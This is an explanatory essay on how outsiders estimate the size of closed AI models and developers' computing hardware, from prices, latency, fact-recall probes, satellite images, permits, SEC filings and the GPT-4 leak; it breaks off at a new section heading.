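Larger models take more chip time to produce each token. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, written for Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) used this to estimate the size of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

He assumed that an Nvidia H200 chip could earn $3 an hour. At that rate, a company that charges $10 per million tokens has to get at least 300,000 tokens an hour, or about 83 a second, out of each chip to cover its costs. A chip works on many users' requests at once, and adding more lowers the cost per token but slows each user's answer. It is hard to make a big model both cheap and fast, so price and speed have to be considered together.

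Erdil used prices and speeds to estimate that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size. At the end of 2024, GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens, GPT-4 Turbo cost $30 and GPT-4o cost $10. GPT-4 Turbo produced at most about 55 tokens a second for each user, while GPT-4o produced 100 to 150. Erdil used Epoch AI's model of serving costs to work out how fast and cheaply a company could run scaled-down versions of GPT-4. He assumed GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has not confirmed, which puts GPT-4o at around 200 billion. He thought the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

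His estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet depends heavily on the assumed profit margin. Sonnet cost $15 per million tokens and ran at about 60 tokens a second. Erdil noted that a very well-optimised service might run the original GPT-4 at that speed and price and break even, so the data are compatible with 1.8 trillion parameters if Anthropic made no profit. He got to about 400 billion by assuming a large markup, and also noticed that Sonnet barely slowed down on long prompts. Nobody outside Anthropic knew the markup, which can change the estimate more than fourfold.

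Another difficulty is that running costs mostly reflect a model's active parameters, not its total. Erdil worked from shrunken copies of GPT-4, and so in effect assumed that GPT-4o activates the same share of its parameters as GPT-4. If GPT-4o activates a smaller share, the same price and speed would fit a larger total.

Erdil's broader finding is more reliable than his estimate for any single model. He argued that the leading models became about ten times smaller after GPT-4, reversing years of growth. Open models gave him separate evidence. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion, both outperformed the original GPT-4 on an index that combines many tests. He attributed the change to demand for AI services, which had made running costs matter more, so developers trained smaller models on more text or on the outputs of larger models (a technique called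 distillation). This was a major change in how companies build AI, and outsiders could infer it from prices although no developer had announced it. He expected the next generation to return to GPT-4's size or slightly exceed it.

Speed also carries information about architecture. When every token in a prompt draws on every earlier one, a design called full attention, the work grows with the square of the prompt's length. In 2026 Epoch AI tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. It sent prompts of between about 50,000 and 900,000 tokens, asked for a one-word reply, and measured the wait for the first word. It then fitted the curve

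delay = α + βx + γx²

where x is the prompt length in millions of tokens. The number to watch is γ, which would be zero if the delay grew in a straight line. Epoch AI got 8.0 for Terra and 10.4 for Sol, against −0.2 for Sonnet 5, which is zero within the error. The measurements for Opus 5 were too noisy to settle the matter, though a straight line fitted them well enough.

Adding 10,000 tokens to a prompt delays Terra's reply by 0.07 seconds if the prompt is 100,000 tokens long and by 0.22 seconds if it is a million. For Sonnet 5, the delay is 0.13 seconds in both cases. The companies' prices fit this pattern. OpenAI doubles its input price for GPT-5.6 prompts above 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length. Epoch AI concluded that full attention plays a much smaller part in Claude's handling of long prompts than in GPT-5.6's. Some open models have also reduced their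 use of full attention. Kimi K3, for example, has three layers of a kind of attention that needs less computation for every layer of full attention.

A follow-up found that γ fell from 11.7 for GPT-6 Sol to 4.8 for GPT-6.1 Sol, so OpenAI evidently changed the design or how it runs the model between those releases. These measurements don't give a parameter count, because the delay also depends on how many chips a company assigns to each request.

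However, the test exposes a problem with NightVision. Ellis and colleagues estimate the number of layers from the part of the delay that grows with the square of the prompt length. For Sonnet 5 that part is close to zero, so their formula would give almost no layers. They had a milder version of this problem with the Qwen 3.5 models, which did not fit the same line as the others. According to Epoch AI, those models use the same three-to-one mixture of attention layers as Kimi K3.

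### Obscure facts as a measure of size

In April 2026 Li, the chief scientist of Pine AI, a start-up that makes AI assistants, proposed estimating a model's size from the facts it can recall, without using prices or hardware. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) argues that better training methods can give a small model reasoning skills that once needed a large one. But a model can't work out the year a small town was founded by reasoning, so it has to store the date. Picking one year out of about 500 plausible ones takes 9 bits of information, because 2⁹ is 512. Earlier research suggested that a language model can store between 2 and 4 bits of fact per parameter. The number of facts a model can recall therefore sets a minimum for its number of parameters.

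Taken literally, that minimum is too low to help estimate a model's size. Li's test has 1,400 questions, and at 9 bits each the answers would fit into about 6,300 parameters. Li instead bases his estimates on a statistical pattern. Training text mentions a few facts very often and most facts rarely, and larger models retain more of the rare ones. On a suitably graded list of questions, each tenfold increase in size raises the score by about the same amount.

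Li's list has seven groups of 200 questions, ranging from common knowledge to extremely obscure facts. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. A model could not write the hard ones without knowing the answers, so Li drew them from the public database Wikidata and from records of computer scientists' publications. He sorted the questions using six models of increasing size, from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question went into a group if that group's model could answer it and the next smaller one could not, and the seventh group held the questions that none of the six could answer. Naming the capital of Norway is an easy question, while naming the country that contains a mountain called Tadekho Hill (Canada) is a very hard one.

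In the original version, a correct answer scored 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, with half marks for some partial answers about researchers. A model's overall score A was the average over the seven groups. Li then plotted the scores of 89 open models against their known sizes and fitted a straight line:

A = 0.147 × log₁₀(N) + 0.132

where N is the number of parameters in billions. To estimate the size of a closed model, he turned the equation round. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.719, which gives

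log₁₀(N) = (0.719 − 0.132) / 0.147 = 3.99

so N is about 10^3.99 billion, or 9.8 trillion. Li reported 9.7 trillion, and the difference is only rounding. The figure spread quickly on Twitter.

Such estimates are fragile because doubling a model's size raises its score on that line by only 4.4 percentage points. A small bias in the questions or the marking therefore causes a large error in size, and a score 10 points too high would make a model look nearly five times its real size. Li also extended the line well past his data, since GPT-5.5 lay far beyond the largest open model in the calibration, which has 1.6 trillion parameters.

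### The dispute over the knowledge probes

Two researchers who sign themselves Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code and published the results on LessWrong. They found two serious faults.

The first concerned negative marks. A small model that guesses at every hard question gets most of them wrong, so its average for the hardest groups falls below zero. Li wrote that he had left these negative averages alone, but his code replaced them with zero. Without that floor, models under 1 billion parameters averaged about −0.39 instead of 0.05, while models above 500 billion fell only slightly, from 0.57 to 0.51. This makes the fitted line much steeper, so the same lead in score corresponds to a much smaller lead in size.

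The other fault was in the questions. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of the 1,400, mostly hard ones, as ambiguous or wrong. A quarter of the questions about researchers used names that several prominent researchers share. One question asked which country contains Cape Simpson and accepted only Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson.

With both faults corrected, GPT-5.5 came out at about 1.5 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.7 at 1.1 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence did not present 1.5 trillion as the true size. They took the fall from 9.7 trillion as a sign that the method was too sensitive to choices Li had not justified. Their corrected line fits the open models less well, with size explaining about 82% of the variation in scores instead of 92%. The 90% prediction interval, the range in which a new model's true size should fall nine times out of ten, widens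 from threefold to 5.7-fold either way.

Li credited the two researchers and published a revised version in July. He stopped deducting marks for wrong answers, so no group's average can be negative and floors no longer matter. He also removed 89 flawed questions and refitted the line to 93 open models, which gave a slope of 0.159 and an intercept of 0.242. GPT-5.5 now answers 82.6% correctly, so its estimated size is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The replication's figure is at the bottom of that range, and Li's original 9.7 trillion also falls within it.

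The revised version also shows what GPT-5.5's size would have been under other marking schemes, using the same answers each time:

| Mark for a wrong answer | Estimate with floors | Estimate without floors | 90% interval without floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 trillion | 4.7 trillion | 3.2-fold either way |
| −0.5 | 4.6 trillion | 2.2 trillion | 3.3-fold |
| −1 | 4.9 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 5.4-fold |
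| −2 | 4.4 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 9.9-fold |

Li argues that the simplest scheme is best because nobody can tune it towards a preferred answer. The principle is reasonable and the fit is good, but neither shows that 4.7 trillion is right. The floors also can't fully explain the original estimate of 9.7 trillion. Li's original marking gives 4.9 trillion when applied to the revised questions and calibration models, so other changes between the versions account for about half of the first estimate.

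When wrong answers carry no penalty, a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer, so a model that declines when unsure can look smaller than it is. Anthropic has trained its newer models to decline in this way. On one group of hard questions, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the time and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet 15%. Their overall scores were 51.1% and 72.6%, which correspond on Li's revised line to about 49 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters. Anthropic is unlikely to have shrunk the model more than twentyfold.

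The Claude Opus series shows the same effect. The estimates fall from 1.3 trillion for Opus 4.6 to 236 billion for Opus 4.8 when neither model reasons before answering. Li says this is not evidence that the models shrank, and that estimates for models that often refuse to answer are lower bounds.

### Checks against other evidence

The method is best tested on a model whose size was not used to fit it. Li approximated this by leaving out each open model in turn, refitting the line to the others, and predicting the missing model's size. Half the predictions were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, 72% were within a factor of 2, and 86% were within a factor of 3. Some errors were much larger. Li's line gave an estimate of 490 billion parameters for an Nvidia model that has 70 billion, and 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

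Size estimates for closed models can rarely be checked. One exception is xAI's Grok 4.20, which Elon Musk has said has half a trillion parameters. Li's original version gave 540 billion when the model reasoned before answering and 110 billion when it did not. Reasoning doesn't add parameters, so this fivefold gap was measurement error. The higher figure, which Li generally reported, happened to be close to Musk's. The revised version estimates 689 billion, with an interval from 215 billion to 2.2 trillion. That estimate is 38% too high if Musk is right, which is a good result. But the interval is wide enough to include 250 billion or 2 trillion as well, so the check gives only modest support.

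Xiaomi's MiMo v2.5 Pro allows a rougher check on Li's estimates. Li estimates that it has 1.4 trillion parameters. The versions before and after it both have about 1 trillion, so if the one in between was no larger, the estimate was about 40% too high.

Li's test and Erdil's method give different sizes for GPT-4o. The model scored 65.4% on Li's test, which corresponds to about 390 billion parameters on the revised line, roughly twice Erdil's estimate of 200 billion. The original version had put it at 720 billion. We would expect a gap in this direction if GPT-4o activates a smaller share of its parameters than GPT-4, because price mainly reflects active parameters and recall depends more on the total. Among the mixture-of-experts models Li tested, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters 41%. Benjamin and Lawrence confirmed that a mixture-of-experts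 model with 600 billion total parameters recalls facts about as well as a dense model of the same size. But the two estimates have errors of two- and threefold, so the gap could easily be chance.

The figures agree less well for GPT-4. Its score of 68.6% corresponds to about 620 billion parameters, a third of the unconfirmed 1.8 trillion that Erdil used. Either the line underestimates GPT-4 by almost as much as its interval allows, or the 1.8 trillion figure is wrong, in which case Erdil's estimate for GPT-4o is wrong too.

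Another method tests a model's memory of famous texts instead of rare facts. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, gave models fragments of works such as *Alice in Wonderland* and recorded how often they predicted the next word correctly. Every developer trains on such texts, so differences in training data should matter less than they do for obscure facts. He combined each model's results across many texts and fragment lengths into a single number and fitted a curve relating that number to model size.

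On 19 dense open models, the curve explained 95% of the variation. Nikolić presents his results as lower bounds on size, and the true size was above the bound for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models he tried. He also applied the method to 21 closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. The bounds matched the order of the developers' product lines. They also suggested that some developers had made their models much larger from one generation to the next, while others had kept theirs under a size limit.

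This supports the idea that how much a model remembers indicates its size, but it isn't fully independent of Li's work, because both methods would err in the same direction if a developer found a way to make a model remember more, or less, per parameter than the open models used for calibration. Nikolić also assumes that no developer is trying to distort the signal, which is probably true so far, since developers have had little reason to.

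### What secrecy about size still hides

Outsiders can now say with fair confidence that GPT-5.5 has more than a trillion parameters, and that Grok 4.20 has hundreds of billions or perhaps a couple of trillion. They can't say much about the difference in size between two similar models. Li's interval for GPT-5.4 runs from 334 billion to 3.4 trillion, which overlaps with GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 is probably still larger, because some of the errors should be common to both estimates and cancel out when they are compared. But the Opus series shows that a change in how often a model refuses to answer can look like a change in size.

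Secrecy about parameter counts probably hides less from rival laboratories than from academics, customers and journalists. The main weakness of Li's calibration is that only two of the open models he used have about a trillion parameters or more. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each know the exact sizes of their own large models and could add them to the calibration. A laboratory could also compare a competitor's prices and speeds with what it pays to run its own systems, which would remove much of Erdil's uncertainty about hardware. Nobody has shown publicly that the laboratories do either.

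The count still isn't public. A threefold interval is probably too wide to defeat a claim that the exact figure is secret, if a company ever made that claim in court. Developers can also make each method less accurate if they accept a worse product. They have already stopped providing most output probabilities. A company could also set prices unrelated to its costs or train a model to decline obscure questions, and Anthropic has in effect done the latter for other reasons.

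A larger limitation is that these methods can't determine training compute, which matters more than parameter count for most of the judgements outsiders want to make. The counting formula needs the number of active parameters and training tokens. Li's method estimates total parameters, and a model's prices, speed and answers don't reveal how many tokens its developer trained it on. Compute estimates for closed models therefore usually start from the chips a developer used and how long it ran them.

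## Estimating hardware from buildings, power and company accounts

A few hundred thousand AI chips need as much electricity as a large city, and rows of cooling equipment outside the building. Satellites can photograph most of this infrastructure, and builders need permits for some of it. Publicly traded companies must also tell investors what they spend. Outsiders can therefore measure a developer's hardware better than its models, though they struggle to work out how much of that hardware trained any one model.

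### From photographs to megawatts

The main public source is Epoch AI's database of large AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, the group finds sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings because they had already found a similar Amazon site in Indiana.

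From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse. What distinguishes it is the combination of cooling units, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. The cooling units are the most useful for measurement, because almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Epoch AI counts the units, measures their fans, and estimates how much heat each can remove from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. It then calculates

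IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the power that goes to the computers. The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies, which the cooling units must also remove.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated that the towers could provide 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

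Permits also help where cooling equipment is hard to see. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application lists the number and power of the generators. Builders often install enough generators to run the whole site, so their total capacity is a fair guide to its peak power. This works less well for the largest AI sites, which increasingly install much less backup.

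Epoch AI thinks that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Where it had another figure for comparison, the cooling method gave between 77% and 118% of that figure. This slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted it using some of the same figures. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a building far too small to use that much.

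Missing sites are a bigger problem than inaccurate estimates of known ones. In December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Sites below 100 MW are easy to miss, as are standard Amazon buildings, which have no obvious fans outside.

The research company SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images to model data centres and sells its model to private clients, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A developer that declines to state its capacity is therefore unlikely to keep it secret from a rival willing to pay.

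### Colossus 2

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX and the successor to xAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a profile last updated in August 2026, puts the site's IT power at 946 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

A rough chip count takes one division. On the assumptions Epoch AI used for Grok 4, an H100 and its share of the server and other computing equipment need about 1.42 kilowatts:

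946 MW / 1.42 kW ≈ 670,000 H100s

Epoch AI's own estimate is 1.11 million H100-equivalents, two-thirds higher, because the site uses Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 chips. Each needs about 2.15 kilowatts, 1.5 times as much as an H100, but does about 2.5 times as much work in the 8-bit number format that Epoch AI believes most leading developers train in. The site has room for about 440,000 of these chips, and 440,000 × 2.5 gives roughly 1.1 million.

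The number of chips came from SpaceX itself. In the prospectus it published before selling shares, SpaceX described the site in stages:

| Stage | Chips | Server power | When Epoch AI thinks it was running |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | 110,000 | 210 MW | October 2025 |
| Second cluster | 110,000 | 220 MW | April 2026 |
| Next expansion | At least 220,000 | Over 400 MW | June 2026 |

These add up to 440,000 chips and 830 MW. Epoch AI multiplies server power by 1.14 to allow for other computing equipment, which gives 946 MW. The estimate is therefore the company's own figure with an adjustment, rather than a measurement from satellite photographs. The photographs helped show that SpaceX had finished the planned expansion. By June the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the gas turbines about 900 MW, both a little below the final estimate.

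Cleanview, which tracks data centres and energy projects, estimates that SpaceX's largest machine has roughly 550,000 chips, a quarter more than another outside estimate. Cleanview may be counting chips for a later stage, since it also mentions capacity under construction. Either way, the two estimates differ by much less than the threefold uncertainty in estimates of a closed model's size.

### Chips inside the building

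Power is a poor guide to computing capacity unless an outsider also knows the type of chip. The database shows how widely the ratio between the two can vary. The last column in this table divides Epoch AI's power figure by its computing capacity figure.

| Site | Main chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner (Anthropic) | Google TPU, seventh generation | 210 MW | 293,000 | 0.72 |
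| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | Nvidia B300 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon) | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Horinger (Huawei) | Huawei Ascend 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.10 |

New Carlisle, in Indiana, came first in November in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. It had about 10% more power than Colossus 2, but it has about a quarter less computing capacity.

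When nobody has disclosed the chips in a building, Epoch AI infers them from sales. In January 2026 it published a database of chip sales, built from financial reports and analysts' estimates because exact figures are rarely public. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the total then exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI looks up which chips the building's owner was buying and assumes that they go into service about three months after the sale. It would therefore assume that a Google data centre that opened in early 2026 contains a mix of Google's sixth- and seventh-generation chips.

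Guesses about which chips a site uses can be badly wrong. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to its database, records a correction on 6 November 2026 to Huawei's site at Wuhu, in eastern China. Epoch AI had assumed that the site ran about 100,000 Ascend 910C chips, but revised this to a mixture of 910Cs, older and newer Huawei chips, and 83,600 of Nvidia's H20, a slower chip made for the Chinese market. Estimated computing capacity fell from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000, while estimated power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW.

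### Buildings and the models they train

Even an exact chip count would not show which model was trained in a building. A developer can divide a site among many jobs, and much of the work is answering users' questions. Colossus 2 has three users: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool. Epoch AI says that arrangements between AI developers and the cloud companies they rent computers from are often secret. It lists Google DeepMind as the user of Google's Omaha site but labels this "speculative".

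Epoch AI also publishes a table of capacity over time. It lists Anthropic as the user of the older Colossus 1 site on every date back to 2024, although Anthropic agreed to rent capacity there only in May 2026. Adding up the rows would therefore overstate Anthropic's past computing power.

Capacity sets a ceiling on training compute, but usually a loose one. Running at full size, Colossus 2 could supply Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute in about nine days. SpaceX has disclosed that it was training Grok 5 there, but outsiders still can't tell whether the run used a tenth of the site for a month or all of it for three months, a thirtyfold difference in compute.

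The ceiling is more informative about a whole company. The record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This trend bears on how fast AI might advance, and outsiders can estimate it without any developer's cooperation. Secrecy about training hardware therefore does little to hide the scale of an American developer's ambitions from a foreign government with its own satellites.

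### How chip makers disclose their products

Outsiders can convert megawatts into computing power because chip makers publish their chips' specifications. Nvidia keeps its chip designs secret, but its data sheets give each chip's speed and power draw, which customers need in order to plan a data centre.

Google had less reason to publish, because at first it built AI chips only for itself. It announced its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in May 2016, after using it in its data centres for more than a year. In 2017 Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google published *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, which described the chip's grid of 65,536 small multipliers and peak speed of 92 trillion operations a second, and compared it with the processors that Google might have bought instead. A few weeks later Google presented the second generation of the chip.

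Google hid the chip while a rival might have gained most from knowing that it worked, and published the details once a better one was ready, as the commercial argument for secrecy predicts.

Google now supplies TPUs to other companies, so it has the same reason as Nvidia to advertise their performance.

Huawei had said little about its chip plans in the years after the United States restricted its access to advanced manufacturing. In September 2025, at its annual conference in Shanghai, it set out a schedule for new Ascend chips through 2028, with their speeds and types of memory. The schedule put the 950PR in early 2026 and the 950DT at the end of that year. Huawei needed Chinese customers to believe that it could replace Nvidia, and a public schedule was one way to persuade them.

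Huawei's disclosure of its chip schedule is of some use to outsiders. When Epoch AI corrected its figures for Wuhu, it listed about 33,000 of Huawei's 950PR chips as already installed and forecast that the 950DT would follow. But a schedule that gives a chip's speed doesn't show how many chips Huawei can make, which is the main uncertainty about China's computing power. Horinger, one of Huawei's large sites, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

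### Confidentiality agreements with local governments

Data center builders often ask local officials to sign a confidentiality agreement before telling them who wants a site and how much power and water it will need. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, reported in 2025 that 25 of the 31 Virginia localities he looked at had signed at least one. Builders want the secrecy to stop landowners from raising prices and competitors from learning where they plan to expand. Residents complain that they find out too late to object.

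One such dispute took place in Tucson, Arizona, in 2025. County officials had signed an agreement covering a large project known as Project Blue, and residents learned from local reporters that Amazon was the likely user. The city council voted unanimously against the project that August. By early 2026 legislators in several states, including Wisconsin and Florida, had introduced bills to stop local officials from signing these agreements for data centres.

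The agreements delay outside estimates more than they prevent them. Once construction starts, satellite images show the cleared land, and the air-quality permit lists the generators. The tenant's identity can stay hidden for longer, and it affects the estimate. In October 2026, Epoch AI decided that Meta was probably the user of a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, built by the data-centre company QTS. It changed its assumptions about the chips and cut the projected capacity from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million.

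Limiting the agreements would mainly help people who live near the buildings and want to know about electricity demand. Regulators are already arguing over who should pay for that demand. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to explain or reform their rules for connecting large users, as International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports. Limiting the agreements wouldn't require a developer to say what runs inside the building, so the security arguments for hiding a training recipe don't apply. A builder could still object that a tenant's name and power demand reveal its expansion plans, but a rival with satellite images would learn those plans a few months later anyway.

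### What SpaceX and Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The company's executives and bankers can be liable for misleading statements in the filing, so its figures are more reliable than those in interviews or social media posts.

SpaceX published its S-1 on 20 May 2026. In a passage that Willison quoted, the company wrote that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing capacity at Colossus 1 and 2, with a lower fee for the first two months. Either side could end the arrangement with 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total over the full term at nearly $45 billion.

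Anthropic and xAI scored almost nothing on compute in the 2025 Transparency Index. SpaceX then told investors the number and type of chips it had at Colossus 2 and how much power they used. That disclosure undermines the claim that publishing such numbers would do serious commercial harm, though a company may accept some harm to raise $75 billion.

Anthropic filed its own S-1 in confidence in June. Reuters saw a draft in September, and the public version followed on 26 October. Anthropic said that it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025. It listed its main suppliers and the sums involved, which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) collected:

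| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 |
| Google | Google TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 |
| Amazon | Trainium, among others | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 |
| Nscale | Nvidia | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 |
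| Lambda | Nvidia | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 |
| AMD | AMD | Over $20 billion, with no fixed commitment | From 2027 |

Anthropic also expects to spend $125–150 billion on more TPUs between 2028 and 2031.

These sums change quickly. The SpaceX arrangement was worth nearly $45 billion in May, up to $84.5 billion in the draft that Reuters saw, and up to $120.5 billion by late October. SpaceX and Anthropic can cancel it at short notice from early 2027, whereas Anthropic must pay Amazon and Google a minimum whether or not it uses their computers.

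Anthropic did not say how much of its computing capacity comes from each of the four kinds of chip, in percentages or gigawatts. The contracts allow a rough guess. Leaving out the AMD deal and the later TPU purchases, about 43% of the money goes to Google's chips, 39% to Nvidia's, and 17% to Amazon, which also rents out chips other than its own. But these shares are of spending over the next decade, and the present mix of chips could be quite different.

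The missing split limits what outsiders can work out. Muppidi and Huang report in *Future in motion* that Anthropic should have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing power in 2026. That would run 2.8 million H100-equivalents if all the computers were as efficient as those at New Carlisle, or 4.9 million if they were as efficient as the TPUs at Lake Mariner.

Anthropic's October filing left the total of all its commitments blank. International Business Times UK called the figure redacted, but Tom's Hardware noted that companies normally fill in such blanks before they set a share price. Anthropic filled this one in a week later, so the blank was probably a matter of timing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported a total of about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic raised it to $900.9 billion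 on 10 November, according to *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (Observer, 2026).

The total excludes AMD and the later TPU purchases because those deals have no fixed dollar commitment, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). The other seven suppliers in the table account for about $640 billion. That leaves roughly $250 billion for smaller contracts, buildings, interest on leases and anything else Anthropic did not itemise.

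### From spending to an upper bound on training

An upper limit on the computation Anthropic used for training in the first half of 2026 can be calculated from its accounts, but not from its technical documents.

Anthropic spent $2.38 billion of the $8.95 billion on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free use of Claude took at most another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. An upper bound on that remainder should assume that free use cost nothing, which gives $6.57 billion.

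Turning that into chip-hours requires a price. DeepSeek assumed $2 an hour for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At that price Anthropic could have bought

$6.57 billion / $2 = 3.3 billion H100-hours

An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit numbers, and large training runs seldom use more than half of a chip's peak speed. That gives

3.3 billion hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP

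which is about 13 times the chip-hours in Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

The price is the weakest input, but it can be checked against the satellite work. Epoch AI names Anthropic as the sole user of New Carlisle and of Amazon's site in Madison County. The two sites together averaged about 800,000 H100-equivalents over those six months, or 3.5 billion chip-hours. If Anthropic had used nothing else, its $8.95 billion would work out to about $2.60 per chip-hour. It also rented from Google and, from May, SpaceX, so its average price was probably lower, and $2 looks about right or a little high.

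A lower rental price would raise the bound. Epoch AI estimates the cost of building Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion, or about $32,000 per H100-equivalent. Over five years, the length of Anthropic's Broadcom leases, that comes to about 74 cents an hour before electricity and staff. A supplier charging less would lose money, and even at 74 cents the bound is about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have used much more than that for training in half a year, whichever chips it rented.

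The amount that went into any one model must be far smaller. The $6.57 billion also paid for experiments, failed runs, several models, and Anthropic staff's use of Claude. IBM spent about a fifth of its total budget for Granite 3 on the final pretraining run. If that share held for Anthropic, its final runs in the period would total about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but a small model from another company is weak evidence about a large one. Anthropic runs its chips as a shared pool and does not disclose how it divides them between research and customers.

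Later accounts will be harder to convert into amounts of computation. In the third quarter Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing at short notice, and told investors that this cost significantly more than its long-term contracts, so applying the $2 price to that quarter would overestimate how much computation it bought. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so it must now publish accounts every quarter, which will let outsiders follow the trend. The same calculation isn't yet possible for OpenAI, which has filed only confidentially for a share sale that Sam Altman has said won't take place this year.

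Anthropic's filing also shows that the company considers proprietary information about its models its most valuable information. Anthropic disclosed the names of its suppliers and the terms of contracts worth billions of dollars, but in the section on risks it warned investors that hackers, foreign states and its own employees might obtain proprietary information about its models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, one of the listed risks is that people might take jobs at Anthropic under false identities to get that information.

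## Leaks, thefts and what rivals learned

Anthropic's warning about employees with false identities describes a possible threat. Leaks and court cases show what people have actually tried to take from AI developers. They show less clearly whether the developers' rivals gained from it.

### The GPT-4 leak

GPT-4's size stayed secret for about three months after its launch, if the 2023 reports are right. OpenAI has not confirmed them. In June of that year the programmer George Hotz said on a podcast that the model consisted of eight parts with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. In July SemiAnalysis published a fuller account, which described 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, with two of them used for any given token. It put the total at about 1.8 trillion parameters, of which about 280 billion were active. It also reported that the model was trained on 13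 trillion tokens of text, using 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at 32–36% utilisation.

The leaked figures can be checked against each other. The counting formula gives

6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

and the hardware method, with the A100's peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s and the middle of each range, gives

25,000 × 312 trillion × 0.34 × 95 days ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

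The match rules out a careless invention, but a source could still have made up the numbers carefully, or known some of them and calculated the rest.

Hotz and SemiAnalysis agreed on the total parameter count to within a few per cent but disagreed on whether there were eight experts or sixteen. The arrangement of the experts would have been more useful to a competitor than the total.

The most useful thing a rival could have learned from the leak was that OpenAI had made a mixture of experts work at the largest scale anyone had tried. Google had published the basic method years earlier, though. When DeepSeek described its own version in 2024, it started from Google's GShard and explained its changes, such as using smaller and more numerous experts, which were not in the leak. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2, both dense models, overtook the original GPT-4 without using the design.

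The leak probably did OpenAI little harm. It may have persuaded some teams to try a mixture of experts sooner, and many adopted the design over the next two years, but nobody can separate the leak's influence from that of Google's papers.

### The sizes Elon Musk has stated

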